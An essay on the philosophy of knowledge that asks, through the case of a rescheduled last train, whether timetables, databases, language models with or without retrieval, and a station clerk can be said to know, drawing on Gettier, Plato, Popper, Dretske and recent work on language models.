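# Knowing and Storing Information: When a System That Retrieves and Updates Can Be Said to Know

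## What it means to store, retrieve, update and know

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has mostly used people as its examples. Libraries, databases and language models (neural networks trained to continue text) can also hold correct information, supply it on request and be corrected, but philosophers disagree about whether any of that is knowing. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as an object of knowledge and as a tool that extends what human knowers can do, and leaves open whether it might itself become a knower. The answer depends a good deal on what one takes knowing to be.

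Take a simple case. For years the last train from a town's station left at 22:40. The railway then moves it to 22:10. Five things hold a departure time for this train:

- A printed timetable on the station wall. The railway printed it before the change, and it shows 22:40.
- The railway's database. An employee has updated the entry, and a query now returns 22:10.
- A language model whose training ended before the change. When a traveller asks about the last train, it outputs 22:40.
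- The same language model with retrieval, which means that software fetches a current document at the time of the question and places it before the model. It outputs 22:10.
- The station clerk, who has read the notice of the change and tells travellers 22:10.

Which of the five knows when the last train leaves? The clerk clearly seems to know and the sheet of paper clearly seems not to, but the three in between are harder to judge. Comparing answers does not settle the question, because the database, the model with retrieval and the clerk all give the same correct time, and all five would have given the correct time on the day before the change. If the clerk knows something that the others do not, the difference must be in something other than the time she gives.

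### Information, belief and justification

Information here means content about how things are, carried by a signal, a record or a sentence, whether or not anyone takes it in. A timetable, for example, carries information even when the station is empty.

Knowledge is a narrower notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes knowing that something is the case (propositional knowledge) from knowing a person and knowing how to do something. The clerk may know the driver and how to work the ticket machine, but the puzzle about the five holders concerns only whether they know *that* the last train leaves at 22:10.

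Propositional knowledge is usually thought to involve belief, a word philosophers use more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. Belief in this sense doesn't imply doubt or require reflection, so a person believes that she has a head even if she never thinks about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that beliefs guide action and serve as fixed points when a person reasons about something else. If a traveller runs into the station at 22:20, the clerk who believes the new time will suggest a taxi without needing a separate instruction for that situation.

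Justification is what makes a belief well founded rather than a lucky guess. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree about what justification depends on. Internalists hold that it depends wholly on states internal to the believer, for instance on whether the belief fits her evidence. Externalists allow other facts to count, and the best-known externalists, the reliabilists, ask whether the process that produced the belief usually yields true beliefs. An internalist who appeals to evidence would say the clerk's belief is justified because it fits what she read, while a reliabilist would ask how often railway notices, and her reading of them, are right.

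Having good reasons for a belief is also different from believing *for* those reasons. Suppose a clerk read the notice, paid it no attention, and settled on 22:10 because of a dream. She has sufficient reason to believe the new time, but she does not believe it for that reason, which is the kind of justification that accounts of knowledge normally have in mind. Likewise, the fact that a system has a good document available does not show that its answer came from the document.

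### Justified true belief, and a late train

Putting these pieces together gives the analysis that most discussions start from. It sets three conditions, each of them necessary for knowledge and all three together enough for it. For the clerk to know that the last train leaves at 22:10:

1. the train must really leave at 22:10;
2. she must believe that it does;
3. her belief must be justified.

Philosophers often call the view that knowledge is justified true belief (JTB) the traditional analysis. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its twentieth-century critics were the first to articulate it, and that the story of its long acceptance before them is something of a convenient fiction.

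The truth condition already rules out some cases. Once the railway has rescheduled the train, neither the printed timetable nor the model without retrieval can know when it leaves, even though neither has changed. Knowledge must be true, and both still give the old time.

Most of the difficulty in deciding whether machines know things starts with the belief condition. A sheet of paper has no beliefs, but philosophers disagree about whether language models do. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the positions in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. At one extreme, some philosophers dismiss talk of a model's beliefs as a category error. At the other, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have beliefs, because people rightly describe them as answering questions and answering a question presupposes beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are among those in between. They find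 good evidence that models have internal states that represent things, but worry that the outputs change too much with the wording of a question for those states to be stable beliefs.

Some epistemologists think there is a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want to count the students who say "Vienna", regardless of their grounds. This sense doesn't require justification, but it still requires belief, so it is of limited help to anyone who wants to say that the database knows the time of the train.

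JTB also has a problem unrelated to machines. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that a person can meet all three conditions and still not know. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who correctly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion too. In his first case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he is justified in believing it, but it is not knowledge.

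The printed timetable yields a case of the same form. A traveller arrives on the evening after the change and looks at the sheet on the wall. It has been right for years, the line is very punctual, and she has no reason to suspect anything. She forms a belief with two parts:

(a) The last train is due at 22:40, and it will leave when it is due.

From this she deduces:

(b) The last train will leave at 22:40 tonight.

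Belief (a) is false, since the train is now due at 22:10. But tonight a signal fault holds the train at the platform for half an hour, and it leaves at 22:40. So (b) is true, the traveller believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Almost nobody would say she knew it, though. The sheet on the wall has no connection with the signal fault, so it matches the actual departure time only by accident. The reference article *Gettier problem* describes a similar, older case of Bertrand Russell's, in which Alice reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

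One obvious repair requires that the belief not rest on any falsehood. This rules out the late train case, because (a) is false, but not a variant modelled on a well-known example of Alvin Goldman's, in which a driver in a county full of fake barn fronts happens to look at the one real barn. Suppose the station hall has ten timetables, nine of them out of date, and the traveller happens to walk up to the current one. She reads 22:10 and believes it. She has inferred nothing from a falsehood, but she would have believed 22:40 if she had stopped at a different sheet. Many philosophers deny that she knows. Philosophers have since proposed other repairs, but none has won wide acceptance, and some now doubt that knowledge can be broken down into conditions at all.

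A person with beliefs and good grounds can give the right time without knowing it. This supports a fairly modest conclusion about the five holders, that a machine's right answers are not enough for knowledge either, whatever one thinks about its beliefs.

### People store and retrieve too

The clerk knows the time of the last train, but she also stores it, as the database does. She is not thinking about it while she eats lunch, and she has to recall it when somebody asks.

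In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, Socrates and the young Theaetetus are looking for a definition of knowledge when Socrates distinguishes possessing something from having it (197–199, in the English translation published by the Perseus Digital Library). A man who has bought a cloak but is not wearing it possesses the cloak, though he does not have it on him. A man who catches wild birds and keeps them in an aviary at home possesses all of them, but in another sense he has none, only the power to go in and take hold of whichever he pleases. Socrates then compares the soul to an aviary that is empty in childhood, and learning something to putting a bird into it.

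There are therefore two hunts, one in which a person catches a bird to possess it, and another in which he goes into his own aviary to take in hand a bird he caught long ago. Socrates uses the second hunt to explain why an arithmetician who already knows all the numbers still sits down to count something as if he had to find a number out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* gives the two Greek verbs, *kektêsthai* for possessing and *echein* for having, and describes the contrast as one between latent and active knowledge.

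Socrates, however, hoped the aviary would explain how people make mistakes about things they know, and it fails to do this. On this model, someone who takes eleven for twelve has caught a ringdove instead of a pigeon. The clerk could make the same mistake in the week after the change, because she still knows that the train used to leave at 22:40 and under pressure may catch that piece of knowledge instead of the new one. But Socrates objects that she would then go wrong by means of something she knows, and it is absurd that knowledge should make a person ignorant. Theaetetus suggests that pieces of ignorance might be flying about among the pieces of knowledge. Socrates replies that whoever catches a piece of ignorance will take it for knowledge, which is the same sort of confusion the aviary was meant to explain. Explaining that confusion would require a second aviary, holding knowledge about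 the birds in the first, then a third, and so on forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the aviary fails because thinking lies less in the objects a mind contains than in what the thinker does with them.

The objection counts against the aviary as a theory of error, but it does not affect the distinction between possessing and having knowledge. Present-day philosophers make much the same distinction in other terms. A belief is occurrent when it is at the front of a person's mind, and dispositional, or standing, when it is not. Knowledge divides in the same way. While the clerk is asleep, her knowledge that the last train leaves at 22:10 is dispositional, and it becomes occurrent when a traveller asks her about the train. Nearly everything a person knows is dispositional at any given moment. Storage therefore does not by itself rule out knowing; if it did, the clerk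 would stop knowing about the train each time her attention moved elsewhere.

In 1966, Colin Radford described a puzzle about retrieval. Albert takes a quiz on English history. He thinks he does not know when Queen Elizabeth died, but he guesses 1603 and is right. He also gets many of the other questions right, because he once learned the answers and has retained them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some philosophers reply that Albert does believe it, tacitly, without noticing. Others reply that he does not know it, perhaps because he has no justification from his own perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that many ordinary speakers tend to agree with Radford. Albert is close to a human version of the problem case, since he gives correct answers but has no view of his own about whether they are correct.

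### How each system holds and changes the time

The printed timetable is the simplest of the five. The railway cannot change what is printed, so it has to send somebody to replace the sheet.

A database keeps its content in tables. In the railway's table, one row represents the last train and one column holds departure times. A query specifies the row and column, and the software returns the value stored there. To update the entry, an employee or another program specifies the same row and column and supplies a new value, and the software replaces 22:40 with 22:10. Later queries return the new time, and the old one is lost unless the designers set up a log. The update changes only that entry. If another table lists a bus that meets the 22:40 train, that listing stays wrong until someone corrects it, unless a programmer linked the two entries in advance.

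A language model contains no such row. As Millière and Buckner explain, it is a network of connected nodes in which every connection has a numerical weight, and the weights determine what output follows from a given input. Training works on text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it:

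P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A procedure then measures the difference between the prediction and the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words. Afterwards, they train the model on examples of good responses and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it holds a conversation instead of only continuing text.

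If the training texts repeatedly gave 22:40 as the time of the last train, these adjustments will have made "22:40" a probable continuation of a question about it. That tendency is all that corresponds to the database entry. The model retains the information across weights that also help to produce sentences on every other subject. By contrast, an imaginary machine that Ned Block described in 1981 carries on intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

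The weights stop changing when training ends, so the railway's decision has no effect on them. The model will go on giving 22:40 unless the developers train it again on newer text or use one of several techniques for editing particular facts in the weights.

Retrieval leaves the weights alone and changes the input. When a traveller asks about the last train, software turns the question into a search, looks through a collection of documents, and picks out the passages that match best. It then puts those passages into the model's input together with the question. The model computes its probabilities as before, but now given a page that shows 22:10, and "22:10" becomes the likely continuation. The same weights produce both answers:

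P("22:40" | question) is high, and P("22:10" | current timetable, question) is high.

The railway updates such a system by replacing the document. If someone switches off the search, the model goes back to giving 22:40. Even with the search on, the system can give the wrong time, either because the search returns an outdated page or because the model gives the time its training favoured despite the retrieved page. It can also be right by luck, like the traveller in the station hall, if the collection holds nine old timetables and one current one and the search happens to return the current one.

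Many current systems add a memory file. A model's weights normally keep no trace of a finished conversation, so the software around the model saves notes as ordinary text. If a user mentions on Tuesday that the last train now leaves at 22:10, the system writes a line saying so. When a new session starts on Friday, the software copies that line, or whatever part of the file looks relevant, into the model's input. For the model, this works like retrieval, except that the system wrote the document itself. To update the information, the system rewrites or deletes the line. If it adds the new time but leaves an earlier note that says 22:40, both go into the input, and the model may answer with either one.

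The clerk reads the notice and takes the new time to be right. Usually she also remembers the old time, as the old time.

### Five answers

Philosophers have answered the question of which of these holders knows in five main ways. Some hold that knowledge can exist without a knower, so a book or a database may contain it even if nobody ever consults it. Others, following reliabilism, hold that knowing means having information from a dependable source and using it. A more demanding view requires the knower to have some awareness of its own grounds and limits, but not certainty, since fallibilists accept that one can know on grounds that leave room for error. Others think that knowing requires understanding how facts relate to one another, which shows in explaining them and handling new cases. And some hold that a knower must answer to other people for what it says, by giving reasons when challenged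 and taking responsibility when wrong.

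## The view that knowledge can exist without a knower

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known defence of the idea that a book may contain knowledge even if nobody ever opens it. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), he complained that epistemologists from Locke to Russell had studied the wrong thing by asking what has to be true of a person who can say "I know". He thought that scientific knowledge consists of theories, problems and arguments rather than states of any person, and that scientists often work on a theory without believing it or claiming to know that it is true.

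### Popper's third world

Popper distinguished three "worlds". The first contains physical objects, the second mental states and dispositions to act, and the third the contents of thoughts, including theories and arguments. At the station, the timetable's paper and ink belong to the first world, and the clerk's belief about the train belongs to the second. The information that the timetable states, that the last train leaves at 22:40, belongs to the third.

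Popper also distinguished two senses of "knowledge". Someone who says "I know you are trying to provoke me" is using the subjective sense to describe her own state of mind. An examiner who certifies that a thesis is a contribution to knowledge is using the objective sense, because the certificate concerns what is in the thesis. Objective knowledge does not depend on anyone's believing it or claiming to know it. Popper's third world contains refuted theories as well as good ones, so his objective knowledge can be false, whereas the traditional analysis requires knowledge to be true.

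Popper expected the objection that a book without a reader is only paper with black spots on it. He replied that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left. He also imagined a computer that calculates and prints a long series of logarithm tables. Libraries receive the tables, but nobody ever looks at many of the figures. According to Popper, even these unread figures, which no person wrote, contain objective knowledge. His only condition is that somebody could in principle understand the book, and visitors from space who deciphered the tables after humanity died out would meet it.

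Much of his case depends on the claim that this world is largely independent of the people who made it. People invented the sequence of natural numbers, but they had to discover which numbers are prime. Timetables have unplanned consequences too. Suppose that a train from the coast arrives at 22:14 and the last train now leaves at 22:10. Nobody on the train from the coast can catch the last train, whether or not anyone at the railway has noticed, and a passenger could work this out from the printed timetable. What she discovers is hard to describe as a fact about anybody's mind.

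Popper also thought that people can criticise a theory properly only once it exists outside somebody's head. He summarised the growth of knowledge in a schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Someone starts from a problem (P₁) and proposes a tentative theory (TT). Criticism or testing eliminates errors (EE), and new problems emerge (P₂). A railway planner who wants to get theatregoers home might draft a timetable with a last train at 22:40. Because the draft is on paper, a colleague can compare it with the staff roster and find that no driver is on duty that late. The planners then have to find a driver or move the train.

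### What the two thought experiments show

Popper supported the existence of the third world with two imaginary disasters:

1. A disaster destroys all machines and tools, together with everything people have learned about making and using them. Libraries survive, and so does people's capacity to learn from them.
2. The same disaster also destroys the libraries, so that the capacity to learn from books becomes useless.

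He thought civilisation would restart after much suffering in the first case, but would not re-emerge for many millennia in the second. He intended this difference to make the reality and independence of the third world clearer.

The comparison shows that libraries matter a great deal, but people keep their capacity to learn from books in both cases. In a variant that Popper did not discuss, the libraries survive but nobody can read or work out how to. Recovery would presumably be about as slow as if the books had burned. If the first disaster shows that knowledge survives in the library, this variant would seem to show equally well that it survives in the readers. The cases support the claim that books and readers together can bring knowledge back quickly. That could be true even if the books alone are not knowledge, just as farmers could replant a country's wheat fields from a seed bank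 that is not itself a wheat field.

A defender of Popper could reply that the ability to read serves poetry as well as chemistry, so if the survivors recover the periodic table in decades rather than millennia, the explanation must lie in the text of particular books. This seems right, but an opponent can accept it and still call what the books contain information rather than knowledge. On this description, the survivors come to know some chemistry when they read the books, believe what they read and have good grounds for believing it. The thought experiments are compatible with both descriptions, so they do not show that the books contain knowledge and not just the means of producing it.

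This might not have troubled Popper much, since he said that whether he was entitled to use the name "knowledge" was of no interest. The dispute is therefore partly about a word, but he also claimed that written content has properties nobody gave it, and that we learn more about how scientists think by studying theories than we learn about theories by studying scientists. The prime number example supports the claim about content better than the disasters do.

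### Writing that cannot answer

Plato makes an early case against treating writing as knowledge in the *Phaedrus* (274–277). Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus his invention, writing, as a remedy for forgetfulness. Thamus replies that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories, and that their reading will make them seem wise without being so. Socrates then compares written words to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. Written words also reach suitable and unsuitable readers alike, and only their author can defend them against unfair criticism. Socrates prefers words that a teacher has planted in a pupil's soul, because the pupil can explain and defend them.

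The timetable on the station wall has this defect. If a traveller wonders whether 22:40 still applies, rereading the sheet will only show her 22:40 again, but she can ask the clerk whether the time has changed. This is roughly the difference between an informant and a mere source of information.

Socrates goes further and says that writing can only remind people of what they already know. This is too strong, because a traveller who has never visited a town can learn the time of its last train from an accurate timetable. If Socrates were right, the surviving libraries in Popper's first disaster would be nearly useless, because there would be nobody left to remind. The complaint about silence is also weaker now, since a language model produces different replies to different questions. A critic who wants to extend it to language models would have to argue that nothing behind those replies can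 defend them.

A more recent case starts from how people talk. Brown and Duguid (2002), in *On Learning and Knowledge*, an excerpt from their book *The Social Life of Information*, draw three contrasts between knowledge and information:

- **Knowledge usually entails a knower.** "Where is that information?" is a normal question, but "Where's that knowledge?" sounds odd, and people ask "Who knows that?" instead.
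- **Knowledge is harder to detach.** People expect a colleague to send them the information she has, but not the knowledge she has.
- **Knowledge has to be assimilated.** Someone can have information that she does not understand, or two pieces of information that conflict. It is much stranger to say that she has conflicting knowledge.

A traveller who has seen a departure time of 22:40 on the wall and 22:10 on her phone has conflicting information, but she does not yet know when the train leaves. Popper would describe the case differently, because his third world is full of contradictions and criticism consists largely in finding them. He could also cite usage that supports him, such as the examiner's phrase "contribution to knowledge". Everyday speech seems to contain both senses of "knowledge", so we cannot use it to decide between them.

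Brown and Duguid also retell some business stories that bear more directly on the disasters. In one, a firm they call ELP bought its rival Grimes, mainly for its intellectual capital, and paid generously for its machine tools and research. ELP discovered only afterwards that Grimes's advantage had lain in what its line employees knew about operating the plant, and by then those employees had all lost their jobs. This is close to Popper's first disaster, except that the machines survived along with the records. The employees' learning was lost, and ELP could not easily recover what it had paid for.

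These are anecdotes, some third-hand, and they are mostly about knowing how to do something. They suggest that Popper was too optimistic about how fast the survivors could rebuild from books, but they are much weaker evidence that a fact like the time of a train cannot be written down in full.

### Language models as cultural technologies

In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that language models belong in the same category as libraries, and that it is a mistake to look for a knower inside them. They describe large models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. The models are cultural technologies because they give people access to what others have produced, as writing, print and library catalogues do, and social technologies because they also reorganise and compress that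 information, as markets and bureaucracies do.

Market prices show how this could work without a knower in the middle. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarises a mass of facts about production that no buyer or seller could survey. A shopper who sees that coffee has become expensive can buy less of it without knowing that a harvest failed. Information about the harvest has affected what she does, though nobody would say the price knows about it. Farrell and colleagues think something similar happens when a person asks a chatbot for help with a job application. In their view, she is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

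Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the *Science* article, puts the position more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He calls language models a new form of information retrieval, and says that worrying about their turning into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He denies that the models have beliefs, desires or intentions. He says that instructing a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

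This account explains the behaviour of the model without retrieval rather well. Railway staff, local newspapers and passengers once wrote that the last train left at 22:40, and the model circulates what they wrote. Circulation passes information from one record or speaker to another, and nothing along the way has to grasp it. Farrell and colleagues add that models tend to be least accurate about matters that are rare in their training data, which may well include the last train from a small town. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) note in *AI as social technology* that the largest models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals.

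Whether models know anything is a separate question. Farrell and colleagues contrast them with intelligent agents, which perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set new goals. In March 2025 they judged AI systems to be very far from having these abilities, though later systems could prove otherwise. Farrell and Shalizi rely less on abilities, and call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But something can pass on other people's information and also know it, as the station clerk knows the new time from a notice without having set the timetable. The conclusion that a model only circulates information therefore needs Shalizi's further claim that it has no beliefs.

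### Libraries or librarians?

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether "bibliotechnism" can account for what models write. This is their name for the view that language models are cultural technologies with no beliefs, desires or intentions. A library fits this description, but a librarian has beliefs of her own and can intend a reader to find a particular book.

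When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if the photocopier was malfunctioning and nobody wanted a copy. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning basic and the photocopy's derivative, and stipulate that only agents with beliefs, desires and intentions produce basic meaning. A bibliotechnist therefore has to say that a model's output, if it means anything, gets its meaning from human writing.

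One difficulty is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think a bibliotechnist can explain this, and they start with simpler programs. Suppose a program picks single words at random from human texts and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The individual words have meaning, but the sentence as a whole is a fluke, like sand blown into the shape of letters. Now suppose another program takes that sentence from a human text and swaps the name to produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

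Grammatical structure alone would not make a sentence meaningful, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. They propose that language models preserve intelligibility. A model produces text that people can understand if it was trained on such text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So even a new sentence such as "If dinner ends at ten, you can still catch the 22:40" could owe its meaning to human authors.

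New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to pick a historical person and invent an unrelated name for them. The model then had to give true facts about the person under that name so that Lederman and Mahowald could guess who it was. It described a "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if no text in the training data uses the name for Robespierre, the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses, as the word on the photocopy did.

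In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then uses those names to describe it. Here the training data could not have referred to the parts, because the picture did not yet exist. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models succeed at both tasks and asked what would follow, without measuring how reliably models do either.

Perhaps the new name gets its reference from some other person. They consider four candidates:

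- **The people who rate answers during training.** They conjecture that models without this training could do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** The maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including one that nobody has ever thought about. But two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced meaningful names.
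- **The user.** A random process might generate the same prompt by chance. They think the resulting name would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising candidate, but doubt that it works as it stands. Suppose a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain. English speakers could learn about the weather from it, yet the croak would not mean "rain".

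The appeal to the user seems stronger than Lederman and Mahowald allow, because in the case they describe, the user set up a guessing game in which the name was to stand for a real person. If the prompt is an accident, a bibliotechnist could deny that the name refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a more general version of this response, which accepts that most model output is meaningful but denies that the new names are. However, this version implies that some text which seems perfectly meaningful is not.

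They also describe an alternative for people who give up bibliotechnism. On a standard theory, a person introduces a new name by intending to use it for something, so if the model had intentions, the same theory would explain how it introduces new names. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. For example, supposing that a woman wants coffee and believes the café sells it predicts a good deal of her behaviour that would be hopeless to work out from atomic physics, whereas supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts nothing that gravity does not predict better.

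Some of what language models do seems to fit this pattern. If a user writes that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may list teaching, research and reading French among Lu's features. The weights could in principle explain the list, but it is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor. This explanation gets worse as the model's answers become less consistent, and if they were inconsistent about everything, an interpretationist would say the model had no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that new names provide some evidence of beliefs and intentions in the interpretationist sense, which need not involve consciousness. This would weaken Shalizi's claim without showing that models know things, since beliefs can be false, as when a librarian is wrong about closing time.

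Later work on meaning in model output has concentrated on names already in use. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch applies the causal theory of reference, associated with Saul Kripke, which holds that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of uses leading back to it. He argues that model-generated text can meet the conditions for reference, at least with proper names and some general terms. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, Green (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial and offers an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do with words. Koch has since defended the causal account. If he is right, "Robespierre" in a model's output refers to Robespierre, but "Marion Starlight" still has no chain of earlier uses behind it.

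*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes something of a middle position. A reader can find meaning in both a book and a model's output, but with a model there is a further question of whether the process that produces the sentences is itself organised around the things they refer to. The paper answers that any such organisation in a language model must be derivative and come by way of language. This makes the model more than a collection of books, but does not give it intentions of its own.

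### What the view implies for the five holders

On Popper's view, the printed timetable still contains objective knowledge after the railway changes the train, because objective knowledge can be false. The database also contains objective knowledge, and its contents are correct.

The language model without retrieval is a harder case. Once it has produced the sentence "The last train leaves at 22:40", the sentence qualifies as knowledge, just as the computer's logarithm tables did. Before anyone asks, there are only the weights, which meet Popper's requirement only if somebody could in principle decipher them. Farrell and Shalizi point out that researchers still find much of the inside of these networks obscure, and that some of what the networks represent may match no human concept. But anyone can get the departure time by asking the model, and perhaps that counts as a way of reading it.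 Popper cared much more about whether a thing could be understood than about how, so he would probably have counted the weights as knowledge.

With retrieval, the model passes on the 22:10 given in the current document, although its weights still favour 22:40. The system as a whole then contains contradictory contents, but the contradiction does not exclude them from the third world.

Only the clerk clearly has subjective knowledge as well. Popper said little about what a machine would need to have it. His definition mentions acquired dispositions to act, which a trained model might be said to have, but he was writing about people and other animals.

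The view therefore allows knowledge to exist in many places, and it is little help in choosing between the five. A traveller who wants to get home needs the correct time, but in Popper's sense the old sheet on the wall contains knowledge just as the updated database does.

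## The view that knowing is having reliable information and using it

An obvious difference between the old timetable and the updated database is whether the time each one shows depends on when the train actually leaves. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on this kind of dependence in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), and summarised it for cognitive scientists in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). His definition does not mention reasons or evidence, partly because he wanted to allow that a frog or a dog could know things.

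### When a signal carries information

Dretske borrowed from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information gets through a channel. A throw of a die reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, which amounts to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. But the quantities that interest engineers are averages over all the signals a channel might carry, and an average has no content. Dretske wanted to know what a single signal tells someone, so he proposed this definition:

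A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1, where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source.

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a property of it, and k is what the receiver already knows. Together with k, the signal must make it certain that s is F, and k alone must not already make it certain. For example, a notice might say only that the last train will no longer leave at 22:40. A clerk who already knows that the railway was choosing between 22:40 and 22:10 can work out the new time from this, but a stranger cannot.

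A signal carries information in this sense only if it has a lawful connection to what it is about, so a coincidental match is not enough. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both happen to be at the same temperature. False content does not count as information either. Dretske compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which an outdated timetable still contains information.

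The view also handles the case of the traveller on the night of the signal fault, since the old sheet would have shown 22:40 no matter when the train left. Dretske makes the same point about a stopped clock in *The Metaphysics of Information*. He thought his theory avoided Gettier's problem altogether, because a person can be justified in believing something false, but a signal can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

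### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gave three reasons for demanding certainty, including the following two. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that the train leaves at 22:10 and the information that it leaves from platform 2, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that it does both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information that met only a lower threshold would also not be enough for knowledge. Someone who blindly draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, although the chance is 0.94.

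His remaining reason concerns copies, and it matters most for machines. According to what he called the xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A departure time may pass from a planner to a database, from there to a website, and eventually into a language model's input, and we would like to say that the information arrives. With a threshold below 1 it can vanish on the way, even though every link passes it on. Suppose each copy has a 0.95 chance of being right if the one before it was right, and no later mistake ever cancels an earlier one. After n links the chance that the copy is right is 0.95ⁿ:

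0.95² ≈ 0.90  0.95³ ≈ 0.86  0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Each link on its own is above a threshold of 0.9, but the third copy is already below it, and after ten links the traveller is only somewhat better off than if she had tossed a coin. If every link has a probability of 1, the length of the chain makes no difference.

Suppes objected in *Probability and information*, a commentary published with Dretske's summary, that hardly anything outside an idealised world meets this standard. Every Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment using one conveys no information. Physicists have long reported their measurements with an estimate of the error. Suppes accepted that copies get worse along a chain, but he thought this was normal in the real world and that people expect it and allow for it.

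Dretske answered that any talk of information treats some background conditions as fixed. He called these channel conditions. An engineer reading a pressure gauge, for example, assumes that its spring has not suddenly weakened and that no prankster is interfering with the needle, though either could happen. If every conceivable fault counted as a real possibility, no instrument would carry any information, much as no refrigerator would be empty if air molecules counted as contents. Dretske admitted that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

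This seems right about the prankster, but it is less convincing about the Geiger counter, whose false clicks occur in normal use. Dretske could say that a click carries vaguer information, such as that there is probably radioactive material nearby, but then signals carry much less information than people take from them. Language models make the difficulty worse. If a model gives the wrong time for 5 trains in 100, those errors are part of how it works and cannot be set aside like a broken spring. On a strict reading, its answers carry no information about departure times, even when they are right. It seems more sensible to follow Suppes and let information come in degrees, but then we need another explanation of why the person with the bag does not know that her ball is red.

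### What a knower adds to the information

For Dretske, a person knows that s is F if she believes it and the information that s is F causes or sustains her belief. The word "sustains" covers a clerk who first believed the new time because of a rumour and later read the notice. Her belief becomes knowledge once she holds it because of the notice.

The belief must also depend on the right feature of the signal. Suppose a woman's friend has promised to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. If this pattern makes her believe that her friend has arrived, she knows it. She does not know it if any knock would have convinced her and somebody else might have been at the door. A similar check on the language model with retrieval would be to change only the time on the retrieved page, from 22:10 to 22:25. If the model now gives 22:25, its answer depends on the time on the page. If it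 still gives 22:10, the original page was correct but was not the reason for the answer.

Dretske thought that information was necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. A visitor who asks the way at an information booth and gets a correct answer in German has been given information, but she does not know the way if she cannot understand German. Someone who hears a fact from an expert but does not believe him does not know it either. Dretske argued that a computer or a library could operate exactly as it does now even if everything passing through it were false. A database stores and returns 22:40 in the same way as 22:10. But animals need their conclusions to be true, because they have to find food and avoid danger.

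On this account, belief involves discarding information. The sight of an apple contains information about its colour, its size and whatever is next to it. To recognise it as an apple, a system has to ignore these details and respond to apples of every sort in the same way. Dretske said that we could not credit a computer with recognising anything if it merely passed along what it received.

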